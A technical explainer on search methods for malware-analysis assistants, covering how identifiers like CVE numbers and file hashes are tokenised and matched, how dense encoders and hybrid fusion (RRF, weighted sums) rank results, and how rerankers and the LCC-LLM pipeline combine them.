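BM25 can match an identifier as a unit only if the index stores it as one term. That depends on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into terms. Three common tokenisers treat the same strings differently:

| Text | Elasticsearch's standard tokeniser | Lù's pattern | Splitting at spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2031-40817? | CVE, 2031, 40817 | CVE, 2031, 40817 | CVE-2031-40817? |
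| T1055.012 | T1055.012 | T1055, 012 | T1055.012 |
| 192.0.2.1 | 192.0.2.1 | 192 | 192.0.2.1 |
| update1.example | update1, example | update1, example | update1.example |

The default tokeniser in Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, splits words at hyphens. Elastic's *Standard tokenizer* shows it cutting "Brown-Foxes" into two terms, and the same rule cuts up a CVE number. Older versions kept such numbers whole because they treated a hyphenated term containing a digit as a product number, according to *Standard Tokenizer*, a page from an earlier Elasticsearch manual. The tokeniser splits less predictably at dots. In *Need help to understand how standard tokenizer works*, a user of Elastic's forum found that "mark.cuban" stayed whole while "mark1.cuban" became two terms. Whether a domain name stays whole can therefore depend on whether a digit comes before the dot.

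Lù's program keeps only runs of at least two letters, digits or underscores. It drops the single digits in 192.0.2.1, so a search for that address matches any text that contains the number 192.

Splitting the CVE number makes record B look relevant because the query now shares "cve" and "2031" with it. B's score rises from 0 to 0.64, compared with 1.19 for record A. If the analyst mistypes the number as CVE-2031-40871, A and B tie at 0.64, and the system returns two records about the wrong vulnerabilities. In a large collection, "40817" could also match a network port or a CVE number from another year.

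Splitting only at spaces causes a different problem because punctuation stays attached to the identifier. The index treats "CVE-2031-40817?" at the end of the query and "CVE-2031-40817:" at the start of record A as unrelated terms. Borah and colleagues' published algorithm appears to split queries this way, so their CVE pattern may be recovering matches that BM25 misses.

A safer design extracts identifiers with patterns before the tokeniser runs, stores them whole in a separate field, and treats queries the same way. Elastic also offers a tokeniser that recognises web and email addresses.

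### When the same thing has several spellings

Threat reports often defang addresses so that nobody opens one by accident. For example, a report may print https://update1.example as hxxps://update1[.]example, so an exact search for the address as it appears in the malware sample finds no match. The system can convert defanged addresses back before indexing and keep the original text for display.

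Differences in letter case also cause missed matches. Tools print the letters in a hash in upper or lower case, and people sometimes write CVE numbers in lower case. Domain names aren't case-sensitive either, so a system can safely convert all of these to one case. Converting the part of a web address after the domain isn't safe, because /Load and /load may be separate files on the server.

Windows has two versions of many functions that handle text. CreateFileA accepts text in an older encoding and CreateFileW accepts Unicode, but a report may just refer to CreateFile. Removing the final A or W lets the names match, but the program must do this before converting the names to lower case. Otherwise it also cuts the last letter from CryptUnprotectData, which password stealers use to decrypt saved passwords.

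Sub-technique T1055.012, Process Hollowing, is one form of technique T1055, Process Injection. If the index stores T1055.012 as a single token, a search for T1055 will miss a report that contains only the longer number. The system should therefore store both numbers for such a report. Evidence of process hollowing also supports T1055, but general evidence of process injection is not enough to support T1055.012.

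### How many digits can a CVE number have?

CVE numbers once had exactly four digits after the year, which allowed 9,999 a year. The CVE Program's *CVE ID Syntax Change (Archived)* explains that since 2014 they can have four or more digits, with no upper limit, and that seven-digit numbers have been in use since May 2016. The CVE Program's *CVE JSON 5.0 schema*, which defines the format of the records, allows up to 19 digits.

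Borah and colleagues' pattern allows four to six digits after the year, so it would shorten CVE-2014-7654321 to CVE-2014-765432, a different number. MITRE warned about this kind of error in a draft guide for programmers, *Technical Guidance for Handling the New CVE ID Syntax (Archived)* (2014). MITRE had seen software shorten CVE-2014-12345 to CVE-2014-1234, a valid number for an unrelated flaw, and nothing alerts the user when this happens. It therefore left CVE-2014-1000 to CVE-2014-1199 unassigned, so that shortening the first five-digit numbers would produce numbers that did not exist.

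Programmers have repeatedly set the digit limit for CVE numbers too low. The US National Vulnerability Database at first rejected numbers with more than four digits, according to eWeek's *Mitre Warns of Issues With Software Flaw ID System* (2014). At the time, Christey Coley, the editor of the CVE list, thought it highly likely that some programs would assume five digits. A developer called glob proposed a pattern for the bug tracker Bugzilla that matched up to seven digits and checked that no further digit followed. That check is worth copying because it makes the pattern reject a longer number instead of shortening it.

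MITRE's strict pattern has no upper limit:

`^CVE-\d{4}-(0\d{3}|[1-9]\d{3,})$`

Here `\d` means a digit, `{4}` means exactly four of them, `{3,}` means three or more, and the vertical bar means "or". The part in brackets accepts either a four-digit number that starts with zero or a number of four or more digits that does not. The symbols at the two ends require the whole string to match, so a programmer has to remove them to search inside a longer text.

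MITRE also offers a looser pattern for untidy text, `CVE[^\w]*\d{4}[^\w]+\d{4,}`, which accepts forms such as "CVE: 2014-1234". The guide also lists CVE_2014_1234 as an accepted form. In most programming languages the pattern doesn't match it, because `\w` includes the underscore, so even official patterns need testing on real examples.

### When the identifier is not in the text

Pattern and spelling rules help only if the indexed text contains the identifier. A CVE record stores its number separately from its description, so a system that indexes only descriptions has no number to match. Cutting records into chunks can also leave text without its number. Borah and colleagues used chunks of 512 characters, and one passage they print for a question about CVE-2024-5022 describes a flaw in Mozilla's Focus browser without giving any CVE number. Adding the record's number to each of its chunks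 would solve both problems.

Sometimes a record does not contain the identifier used in the search. Ampel and Samtani found searches that failed because the query used a nickname, such as Log4Shell, and the record did not. Similarly, Record D describes process injection but does not contain "T1055". BM25 gives no warning in such cases and returns a list ranked by the other words in the query.

### What a file hash identifies

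A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file's contents into a short string (64 characters for SHA-256). The same contents always give the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Two different files could in theory share a SHA-256 hash, but this is so improbable that analysts treat a match as proof that the files are identical. A match on MD5, an older hash function, is weaker evidence because researchers can deliberately create two different files with the same MD5 hash.

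Most vendor reports are about other files, but if a retrieved report lists the sample's own SHA-256 hash, its findings are about that sample, and the only remaining doubt is whether the report is correct.

An attacker can change one byte of a file to give it a new hash, so finding no match in the collection is no evidence that the file is harmless. A search can also fail because a report lists only an MD5 hash and the system searched for another kind. Nobody can convert one kind of hash into another, but the system has the sample, so it can calculate all the common kinds and search for each.

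### Import hashes and similarity hashes

Other fingerprints can find related files, but with less certainty. An import hash covers only the ordered list of libraries and functions that a Windows program imports. If an attacker changes just the server address in a program and rebuilds it, the SHA-256 hash changes but the import hash usually stays the same. Pedraza Pohlenz and colleagues used import hashes only when a SHA-256 search in MalwareBazaar, a public malware archive, did not identify a sample's family. Even so, 1,653 of the 34,692 files in their final dataset have no known malware category.

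A shared import hash is only a hint that two programs are related, because many programs for Microsoft's .NET platform import only the function that starts the platform. The password stealer Agent Tesla can therefore have the same import hash as AsyncRAT, a remote-control tool, and as harmless .NET programs. Unrelated packed files can also match, because the hash covers the imports of the unpacking routine and not those of the hidden program. Related programs can also have different import hashes, because adding one function or changing the order of the imports changes the hash completely.

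Similarity hashes allow partial matches. One of them, ssdeep, cuts a file into pieces at points that depend on its contents, turns each piece into one character and joins the characters into a fingerprint. A small edit changes only a few characters, so the fingerprints of the two versions remain similar. The tool scores their similarity from 0 (no match) to 100. TLSH instead counts short byte patterns throughout the file and records which are common. Its score measures distance, so 0 means the files are identical or nearly identical, not that they failed to match as in ssdeep, and higher numbers mean they are less alike.

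An ordinary inverted index cannot find these partial matches, because it treats two slightly different fingerprints as unrelated terms. The system has to compare the sample's fingerprint with stored ones and choose a similarity cut-off. A looser cut-off finds more related files but also more false matches, such as unrelated programs that contain the same large library. Packing can make two versions of one program look unrelated. A close match is a good reason to retrieve the report on the similar file, but that report is external knowledge, not sample evidence.

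## How are passages found by meaning?

Keyword search has few useful words to match when a report and a question describe the same behaviour differently. Record D, the vendor report, describes code injection, but the only words it shares with the behaviour question are "into", "and" and "it", which carry almost no weight in a large collection. Dense retrieval can still find the report because it compares vectors that represent what the texts mean.

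### From text to vector

An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a vector. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a starting vector. It then adjusts each token's vector to fit the surrounding words, so "loader" gets different vectors in a malware report and a text about farm machinery. Finally, it combines the token vectors into one, often by averaging them. The four encoders that Ampel and Samtani tested on CVE descriptions produce vectors of 384 or 768 numbers.

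The system encodes the collection in advance and stores the vectors. Encoding the 340,536 CVE descriptions on one workstation took about four minutes with the smallest encoder and half an hour with the larger ones. When a question arrives, the system encodes only the question. Vectors from different encoders are not comparable, so switching encoders means encoding the whole collection again.

### How encoders learn which texts match

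Encoders learn from pairs of matching texts, in a process called contrastive training. The pairs can be questions and answers or, as in *Predicting known Vulnerabilities from Attack News* (2026), attack descriptions and the CVE records they involve. For each question q, the training program measures how similar its vector is to that of the matching text c⁺ and to those of some non-matching texts c⁻. It then calculates a loss, which is high when a wrong text scores close to the right one or above it. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) gives the usual formula, called InfoNCE:

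loss = −ln [ exp(s(q, c⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(q, c⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(q, c⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here s is the similarity of two vectors and τ is a small number that magnifies differences. The program adjusts the encoder to lower the loss, which moves matching vectors together and the others apart.

The wrong texts usually come from the other pairs in the same batch. Ampel and Samtani trained on batches of 64 pairs, so each text had one right CVE description and 63 wrong ones. With their setting of τ = 0.05, a right description at similarity 0.80 and a single wrong one at 0.30 give a loss of 0.00005, so the encoder learns almost nothing from the comparison. If the wrong one is at 0.75, the loss is 0.31. Developers therefore often add hard negatives, which are wrong texts that closely resemble the right one. Without them, an encoder gets little training in distinguishing records A and B, because a random batch will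 rarely contain two records so alike.

### Cosine similarity and nearest neighbours

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching numbers. The bottom is the product of their lengths, so only direction affects the result. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at a right angle.

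Suppose an encoder produces just two numbers per text. The first is high for texts about running code inside other programs, and the second is high for texts that read like vulnerability records. (Real encoders produce hundreds of numbers, few of which have such a clear meaning.) The behaviour question might get the vector (9, 3) and the CVE question (3, 9).

| Record | Vector | Cosine with the behaviour question | Cosine with the CVE question |
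|---|---|---|---|
| A, the right CVE record | (2, 8) | 0.537 | 0.997 |
| B, one digit different | (2.1, 8) | 0.547 | 0.998 |
| C, the ATT&CK entry | (6, 5) | 0.931 | 0.850 |
| D, the vendor report | (9, 1) | 0.978 | 0.419 |

For the behaviour question and record D, the numerator is 9 × 9 + 3 × 1 = 84 and the denominator is √90 × √82 ≈ 85.9, which gives 0.978. Record D ranks first and record C second, so a system that keeps the top two results has both the description of the behaviour and the technique number.

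Picking the k records with the highest cosines is called nearest-neighbour search. With 340,536 vectors of 768 numbers, comparing the question with every record takes about 260 million multiplications, which a modern computer can do in well under a second. For much larger collections, programs such as FAISS, the free library that Borah and colleagues use, can save time by searching only the groups of vectors most likely to contain close matches, but they may miss some. Both methods return k records even if none is relevant, so a question about an invented CVE number brings up the nearest real ones.

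### Why one digit is easy to miss

In the table, records A and B have almost the same vector because their texts are similar apart from one changed digit. The wrong record scores 0.001 higher on the CVE question. Nothing in ordinary language connects the digits 40817 with a login form, so general knowledge of language doesn't help an encoder tell the numbers apart.

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested how well vectors preserve numbers. They gave 13 encoders 1,000 questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For example, a question might ask who owns over 15% of a company, with one answer giving a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. On average across all number formats, the encoders placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With four-digit whole numbers, they did no better than guessing.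 These results suggest that digits have little influence on a vector. They do not measure how often encoders confuse CVE numbers, because the test required judging which number was larger, which is harder than recognising the same digits.

A search for code can match the topic but return the wrong function, much as a search for one record can return another. *ExecRetrieval* (2026) tested encoders on a collection in which each correct function had four copies, each with one small bug added. When the four leading encoders ranked a faulty function first, it was a buggy copy of the correct function in 91.5% to 99.4% of cases.

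A larger encoder may not help. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) used questions that named a CVE to search for the vendor's release note in a collection that also held 2,000 invented CVE disclosures. MiniLM, a small encoder, succeeded on 13.2% of the questions. E5-large has fifteen times as many parameters but succeeded on only 6.9%. According to the paper, E5-large did worse because it more strongly matched questions about CVEs with texts that read like CVE disclosures, which release notes do not. A program that extracted the CVE identifier and looked it up succeeded every time.

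### Rare names, in 2021 and since

Names can be as hard to match as numbers. In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) tested DPR, a leading encoder at the time, on plain questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" The right answer was in DPR's top 20 passages for 49.7% of questions, compared with 72.0% for BM25. DPR did well on famous people and places but much worse on obscure ones, and the name of a new malware family is also obscure.

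Training DPR on birthplace questions about other people raised its score on birthplace questions from 25.4% to 73.9%. DPR has separate encoders for questions and passages. Retraining only the passage encoder raised the score to 72.8%, while retraining only the question encoder raised it to 45.4%. The vectors for birthplace passages had been bunched together, so even a better question vector could not separate them. But the training also lowered DPR's score on a set of ordinary questions from 80.1% to 62.8%.

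Later work reduced the gap. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) trained an encoder to imitate BM25's rankings and joined its vectors to DPR's. The combination found 73.6% of the answers, slightly more than BM25. Newer general encoders are trained on far more varied material, in one case over a billion text pairs, and many start from large language models. In the number test by Deng and colleagues, encoders built on language models averaged 56% and older types 51%. But *With Argus Eyes* (2026) found that current ready-made encoders regularly fail to retrieve particular entities.

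### Can one vector represent every useful combination?

Better training may not remove every limit. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) argued that the number of dimensions in a vector, meaning how many numbers it contains, restricts which sets of results a system can return.

The two-dimensional example shows why. Going around the origin, the four records lie in the order D, C, B, A, and back to D. The two records closest in direction to a question are always next to each other in this order. A question can therefore return D and C, C and B, B and A, or A and D, but no wording will return the other two of the six possible pairs, A and C or B and D. With a third dimension, the vectors could be arranged so that all six pairs can be returned.

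The general argument counts sets. Suppose a collection has n documents, and for every possible set of k documents there must be a question that returns exactly that set. Suppose also that every right document must score at least 2γ higher than every wrong one, where γ is called the margin. Two questions with different sets must then have vectors at least 2γ apart, because each has to favour a document that the other rejects. Only a limited number of vectors of length 1 can be that far apart in d dimensions, which gives the bound:

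C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and therefore d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

C(n, k) is the number of possible sets of k documents from a collection of n. With a margin of 0.1 and a million documents, Weller and colleagues calculated a minimum of 12 dimensions for sets of two, 52 for sets of ten and 425 for sets of 100. By the same formula, being able to return any seven of the 340,536 CVE descriptions takes at least 34 dimensions. Common encoders have at least ten times as many, so the bound alone does not rule out short lists of results.

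The real requirement is higher than this minimum. The team dropped the encoder and used a program to adjust the vectors directly until the vectors could return every pair of documents. For 100 documents, this took more than 18 dimensions, although the formula gives 4. Extrapolating far beyond these small experiments, the team estimated that 768 dimensions would be enough for pairs from up to 1.7 million documents, and 4,096 dimensions for up to 250 million.

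A test called LIMIT has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that an invented person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?", each with exactly two right answers. The best encoders struggled to place even 20% of the right documents in their top 100. BM25 was almost perfect, though its score fell by more than 89% on a small version of the test that replaced the liked things with synonyms. Training an encoder on similar questions barely helped. A vendor report that lists dozens of unrelated indicators resembles a LIMIT document, so a dense search for a single address in it may fail in the same way.

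Too few dimensions cannot be the main reason for these scores. On a version with only 46 documents, vectors adjusted directly solved the task with 12 dimensions, but the best encoder's top two results included fewer than 60% of the right documents. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) also proves that, for sets of k documents in a collection of n, the number of dimensions needed for the best possible margin grows only in proportion to k log(n/k). A collection can therefore become far larger without needing much longer vectors. The best possible margin is about 1/(2√k), or 0.05 for sets of 100, so the margin of 0.1 behind the figure of 425 is impossible in any number of dimensions.

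In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) traced the difficulty to how encoders turn questions into vectors. They kept the document vectors fixed and calculated a vector for each question that would return as many of the right documents as possible. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these vectors reached at least 95% recall, while real encoders rarely exceeded 50%. After training on some of LIMIT's questions, one large encoder answered those perfectly but reached only 6.8% recall on the rest.

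An encoder that kept one vector per token reached 99.8% on the same unseen questions. This multi-vector approach compares each token of the question with each token of the document, so a single matching word still counts even if the rest of the document is about something else. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some collections a single vector would have to be exponentially larger to rank documents equally well. The drawback is that multiple vectors take more storage. An average CVE description has 47 words, so it would need around fifty vectors or more instead of one.

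### How large should a chunk be?

Most systems still use one vector per chunk, which makes the choice of chunk important. Suppose record D's sentence is in a vendor report, in a chunk with three sentences about the HarborMail flaw, and the encoder in effect averages the four. The chunk's vector would be (3.75, 6.25), and its cosine with the behaviour question would be 0.759, compared with 0.978 for record D's sentence alone. The chunk still contains the sentence about injection, but the ATT&CK entry and any report devoted to injection would now rank above it.

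Encoders can miss details even in short passages. In *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025), two popular encoders, given the one-word query "watermelon", ranked an irrelevant passage above a plainly relevant one. Yet cutting the text too short removes context the encoder could use. When Ampel and Samtani encoded full texts instead of the first 384 characters, the mean reciprocal rank rose by about 0.03 for the larger encoders and fell by 0.025 for MiniLM, so the best length depends on the encoder. It may also depend on the search method. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), which compared ways to search code, found that BM25 worked best with whole files or with chunks ten times as large as those used for dense retrieval.

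Splitting security text into chunks by content works better than splitting it at a fixed length. A CVE record or an ATT&CK entry can stay whole, while a vendor report works better with one behaviour per chunk, such as how the malware starts or how it steals passwords. Each chunk should repeat the malware's name and the report's title, because a paragraph that mentions only "the loader" does not identify which one.

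Borah and colleagues used fixed-length chunks that overlap by 20 characters, so text at a boundary appears in both chunks. A CVE number such as CVE-2031-40817 takes up 14 of those characters, so the overlap can keep the number whole but is too short to include the sentence that explains it.

### Choosing an encoder

The choice of general encoder seems to matter less than the choice of chunks. Borah and colleagues tried five encoders in their question-answering system, and accuracy ranged from 88.3% to 92.2%, a difference of four answers out of 103. The best encoder had about fifteen times as many parameters as the smallest and got two more answers right.

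Training an encoder on pairs of security texts improves retrieval modestly. After Ampel and Samtani trained the general encoder BGE on 56,833 pairs of security texts and CVE descriptions, its mean reciprocal rank on newer vulnerabilities rose from 0.726 to 0.757. Adding the short instruction that BGE's developers recommend before each query takes almost no work, and it raised the score to 0.737 without this training, about a third of the gain.

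SecureBERT and CySecBERT learned the field's vocabulary because they were trained on a lot of security text. Both did well when Ampel and Samtani used them to sort exploits into eight types, but the comparison included no general encoder of the same kind, and the task was not search. Learning the vocabulary does not by itself teach an encoder to place a question near its answer, so these models would probably still need contrastive training.

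Code may need its own encoder. Pedraza Pohlenz and colleagues used CodeT5+, which was trained on code paired with text, for decompiled C, and CodeBERT for assembly and raw bytes. CodeBERT had been trained only on higher-level languages, though the team cites a study in which it learned assembly. They encoded each program in overlapping windows of 512 tokens and averaged the results into one vector. That vector is suitable for finding near-duplicate programs, but it cannot show which function steals passwords. Searching code with an English question also requires either an encoder trained to match English with code or English summaries of the functions, like those in TraceRAG.

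The encoder's tokeniser can also determine whether a search succeeds. *PatchSeeker* (2025) describes a tool that matches CVE records with the code changes that fixed the flaws. The record for CVE-2023-25667, a flaw in the machine-learning library TensorFlow, mentions "num_frames", and the fix mentions "multiframe". PatchSeeker's tokeniser split "multiframe" into pieces that did not include "frame", and the tool ranked another change above the fix. An older tool with a smaller model kept "frame" as a token and found the fix.

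## How are the two kinds of search combined and reranked?

BM25 can find the one record that contains a CVE number, and dense retrieval can find a report that describes a behaviour in different words from the question. Hybrid retrieval runs both searches on the same question and merges the results. Systems either merge by rank or rescale the scores first, because a good BM25 match might score 14 while the cosine similarity used in dense retrieval cannot exceed 1. If the raw scores were added, the BM25 scores would determine nearly all of the ranking. Many systems then pass the merged list to a reranker, a slower model that reorders it.

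### Reciprocal rank fusion

Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) ignores the scores and uses only each record's position in each list. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, introduced the formula:

RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (k + r(d))

Here r(d) is the rank of record d in one list, the sum runs over all the lists, and k is a constant, usually 60. For the question "What is CVE-2031-40817?", BM25 returns only record A. The made-up example vectors from the last section rank record B first and record A second.

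| Record | BM25 rank | Dense rank | RRF score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the right CVE record | 1 | 2 | 1/61 + 1/62 = 0.0325 |
| B, one digit different | none | 1 | 1/61 = 0.0164 |
| C, the ATT&CK entry | none | 3 | 1/63 = 0.0159 |
| D, the vendor report | none | 4 | 1/64 = 0.0156 |

Record A wins clearly, so the merged list corrects the dense search's mistake.

Cormack and colleagues chose k = 60 after a pilot experiment in which they merged 30 rankings from different configurations of one search engine. Mean average precision, a measure of ranking quality, was 0.207 with k = 0, about 0.215 with k between 60 and 80, and 0.210 with k = 500. They concluded that the exact value was not critical. Adding k limits the effect of a single system that ranks a document unusually high. With k = 0, a first-place rank adds ten times as much to a document's score as a tenth-place rank, but with k = 60 it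 adds only 15% more.

This makes sense with 30 rankings, because a document that only one system ranks highly is probably irrelevant. But hybrid retrieval combines only two rankings, and they may differ because BM25 found the only record with the right CVE number.

### How RRF can bury the right record

Suppose BM25 ranks the right CVE record first, but the record is missing from the dense list. Another record, about a similar flaw, is tenth in both lists. The right record scores 1/61 = 0.0164 and the other scores 2/70 = 0.0286, so the wrong record ranks higher. Any record in the top 61 of both lists would also rank above the right one. If a system takes 50 results from each search, that includes every record the two lists share.

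Part of the problem is how RRF treats missing records. Zhang (2026) points out in *Top-K Is Not a Budget for Hybrid Retrieval* that a record missing from a list gets no score from it, even though its rank there is merely unknown. If the lists stop at ten and the right record is first in the other ranking but 15th in the dense one, its full score would be 1/61 + 1/75 = 0.0297, enough to rank first overall. Systems therefore often fetch more results than they return. For example, the system in *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) returns five results but fetches 15 from each search.

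Longer lists don't always help. In the example, the right record still loses if its dense rank is 23 or worse. Zhang also found that no single length was best. On one collection, going from 20 to 5,000 results per search improved the ranking for one set of questions and worsened it for another. As a collection of coronavirus research grew over five successive versions, the best length for the same 30 questions rose from 50 to 5,000. The CVE list grows quickly too, so a length that works well now may not keep working.

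A smaller k is another remedy. With k = 5, the right record scores 1/6 = 0.167 and the record ranked tenth in both lists scores 2/15 = 0.133. The right record wins for any k below 8. A system can also multiply each list's contribution by a weight, as in *Do Static Embeddings Add Value to Hybrid Dutch Retrieval?* (2026). But with k = 60, BM25 would need almost seven times the weight of dense retrieval for the right record to win, which would leave the dense search with little influence on the results for questions about behaviour.

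### Adding rescaled scores

The main alternative is a weighted sum of the scores. The system first rescales each list so that its highest score becomes 1 and its lowest becomes 0, which is known as min-max normalisation:

rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

combined score = α × rescaled dense score + (1 − α) × rescaled BM25 score

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the dense search counts. Borah and colleagues apply the weight to BM25 instead, so a published weight can't be interpreted without knowing which search it applies to. *VulTriage* (2026) describes a system that finds vulnerabilities in code and uses a weighted sum of this kind, without the min-max step, to look up matching CWE entries.

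Suppose that in the same example BM25 scores run from 2 to 14 and cosines from 0.60 to 0.80. The right CVE record has the top BM25 score, 14, which becomes 1. It is missing from the dense search's list, so its dense score is 0. The other record has a BM25 score of 5, which becomes (5 − 2) / (14 − 2) = 0.25, and a cosine of 0.70, which becomes 0.5. With equal weights, the right record ranks higher, with 0.5 against 0.375. With α = 0.7, it ranks lower, with 0.3 against 0.425. The two records tie at α = 0.6.

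*LINE Conversation History Retrieval for Personal Memory RAG* (2026) also counts a missing record as 0, which is a common choice. In *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval*, Bruch, Gai and Ingber (2022) instead calculate the missing score, which takes little computation for a dense search because the record's vector is already in the index. They also start the scale at the lowest possible score, which is −1 for a cosine and 0 for BM25, rather than at the lowest score in the list. If the right record's cosine is 0.59, it now ranks first by 0.918 to 0.768, even with α = 0.7. On a scale that starts at −1, cosines of 0.59 and 0.70 are close together, so the large difference in BM25 scores decides the result.

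Bruch and colleagues prove that, for any one question, switching between such scales has the same effect as changing the weight. The choice of scale therefore matters little if the developer tunes the weight afterwards, but a weight tuned on one scale may work badly on another.

### A bonus for an exact match

Borah and colleagues handle identifiers more directly. Their system adds 1.0 to the score of a record that matches a CVE number in the question. If the two rescaled scores lie between 0 and 1, so does their weighted sum, and the bonus places every matching record at or above every non-matching one. A tie is possible only if a matching record scored 0 before the bonus and a non-matching record scored 1.

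| Method | Right CVE record: first in BM25, missing from dense | Other record: tenth in both | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRF, k = 60 | 0.016 | 0.029 | Other record |
| RRF, k = 5 | 0.167 | 0.133 | Right record |
| Weighted sum, α = 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.375 | Right record |
| Weighted sum, α = 0.7 | 0.300 | 0.425 | Other record |
| Weighted sum, α = 0.7, plus bonus | 1.300 | 0.425 | Right record |

The same bonus works with RRF, since the highest possible score from two lists is 2/61 = 0.033.

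The program has to check for the exact CVE number in the question, or record B would get the bonus too. Even a correct match can be unhelpful, because a monthly bulletin that lists the number among a hundred others gets the same bonus as the official record. The bonus can also push out other evidence when a question has two parts. If an analyst asks which ATT&CK technique an attacker would use after exploiting CVE-2031-40817, and the system keeps three results, three passages that mention the number will leave no room for the ATT&CK entry.

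### Which way of merging ranks better?

In the main published comparison, Bruch and colleagues found that the weighted sum, with α = 0.8, ranked results better than RRF, with k = 60, on all nine public datasets they tested. They measured ranking quality with nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant results come earlier. The datasets covered subjects such as medicine, finance and general web questions, and both methods combined BM25 with MiniLM, the small encoder. The gaps were modest, for example 0.753 against 0.730 on scientific claims. The two methods found nearly the same relevant documents, so they differed mostly in how they ordered them.

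They attribute this to RRF discarding useful information about the size of the gaps between scores. The loss matters particularly for identifiers. If one record contains a rare CVE number and the rest share only ordinary words with the question, BM25 may give that record a score of 14 and the next one 3. RRF would treat scores of 14 and 13.9 the same way.

Bruch and colleagues also found that k matters more than Cormack and colleagues had concluded. Lowering it from 60 to 5 improved RRF on eight of the nine datasets and made no difference on the ninth. Setting a separate k for each search was riskier, because a pair of values that raised the score on web questions from 0.425 to 0.451 lowered it on a fact-checking dataset from 0.721 to 0.649.

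More recent results are mixed. Chauhan and Agarwal (2026), in *The Fusion Tax*, tested seven datasets and found that a weighted sum with α = 0.7 was the best way of merging on the five where dense search was clearly stronger than BM25. On the other two, where the searches were about equally good, RRF roughly tied with the weighted sum on one and beat it by 0.801 to 0.717 on the other, which had only 50 questions. RRF did worse than dense search alone on five of the seven datasets. In *IRPAPERS* (2026), merging by score generally beat RRF for combined text and image search, but in *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026), RRF consistently beat a weighted sum for merging the outputs of several rerankers.

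Average scores can hide poor results on the questions that matter most in malware analysis. Chauhan and Agarwal looked separately at questions for which only BM25 had a relevant document in its top ten, which made up at most 7% of any dataset. For 87% to 95% of these questions, the merged ranking with α = 0.7 was worse than BM25's own, even though that weight was good on average. None of these comparisons used security texts, and questions about hashes and CVE numbers are probably much more common in threat analysis. A developer who tunes α on a general set of questions could therefore choose a weight that ranks exact matches too low.

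Chauhan and Agarwal also tried to predict which questions merging would hurt, using 17 features such as question length and the gap between the top two scores. The predictions were weak, and weaker still on datasets the program had not trained on. In security questions, a more obvious clue is a CVE number or a file hash, which pattern matching can detect before any search begins.

### How a cross-encoder reranks the list

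Dense retrieval encodes the question and the record separately, so neither vector depends on the other text. A cross-encoder takes both texts as one input, so at each layer, every token in the question can affect how the model represents every token in the record, and vice versa. It outputs a single relevance score for the pair. The system scores each record on the list this way, then sorts the list by the new scores.

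A cross-encoder can therefore compare details that a single vector blurs together. For the behaviour question, it can match "another running program" in the question with "a separate live process" in the ATT&CK entry. For the CVE question, it processes both numbers together and could detect that 40817 and 40877 differ, but a model trained on ordinary questions may still score two nearly identical records as equally relevant. The reranker's score also replaces the earlier one, so a system that uses an identifier bonus should apply the bonus again after reranking.

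Cross-encoders are slow on large collections because their scores depend on the question, so they have to process every candidate again for each question. At the speed of the larger encoders in Ampel and Samtani's study, a cross-encoder would take half an hour per question to process all the CVE descriptions, but only about a sixth of a second to process 30 of them. Chauhan and Agarwal, who reranked the top 30 from each method, also cite evidence that rerankers become less accurate as the list grows.

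A reranker only reorders the list it receives, so it can't recover a record that neither search returned. In the release-note searches in *Controlling Authority Retrieval*, none of the 159 real notes contained the CVE number in its question, so BM25 could not match on that number, and the dense search usually failed as well.

The merging step can also remove a record before it reaches the reranker. Suppose each search returns 50 records, the two lists share 35 of them, and the system reranks the top 30 after RRF. A record that BM25 ranked first but the dense search missed will be at best 36th, behind the 35 shared records, so it won't be reranked. Such losses happen in practice, though not often. For 77 of the 13,727 questions in Chauhan and Agarwal's datasets, the dense search had relevant documents in its top ten and the weighted sum pushed all of them out. A developer can avoid this by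 reserving places on the reranker's list for the top few results from each search.

### LCC-LLM's retrieval algorithm

LCC-LLM, the Windows malware system from Pedraza Pohlenz and colleagues, combines these methods and adds evidence from the sample. Its inputs are the analyst's question, a set of knowledge collections and, if there is a sample, the output of the static-analysis tools. The algorithm works as follows:

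1. Search one collection with BM25.
2. Search the same collection with dense retrieval.
3. Merge the two lists with RRF.
4. Rerank the merged list with a cross-encoder.
5. Add the top k results to the evidence bundle, and repeat steps 1 to 5 for each of the other collections.
6. Add code evidence from the sample: decompiled code, assembly and the graphs that show how the code connects.
7. Add the sample's other evidence, which consists of suspicious Windows functions, capability matches and header data.
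8. Remove duplicates from the whole bundle.
9. Remove low-confidence items and pass the rest to the language model.

Searching each collection separately keeps a huge one, such as the CVE list, from crowding out a small one, such as ATT&CK. But every collection contributes its top k results even if it has nothing relevant, so a question about one CVE number also brings in k ATT&CK techniques. The system relies on step 9 to remove them by confidence, but the published algorithm doesn't define confidence or give a threshold.

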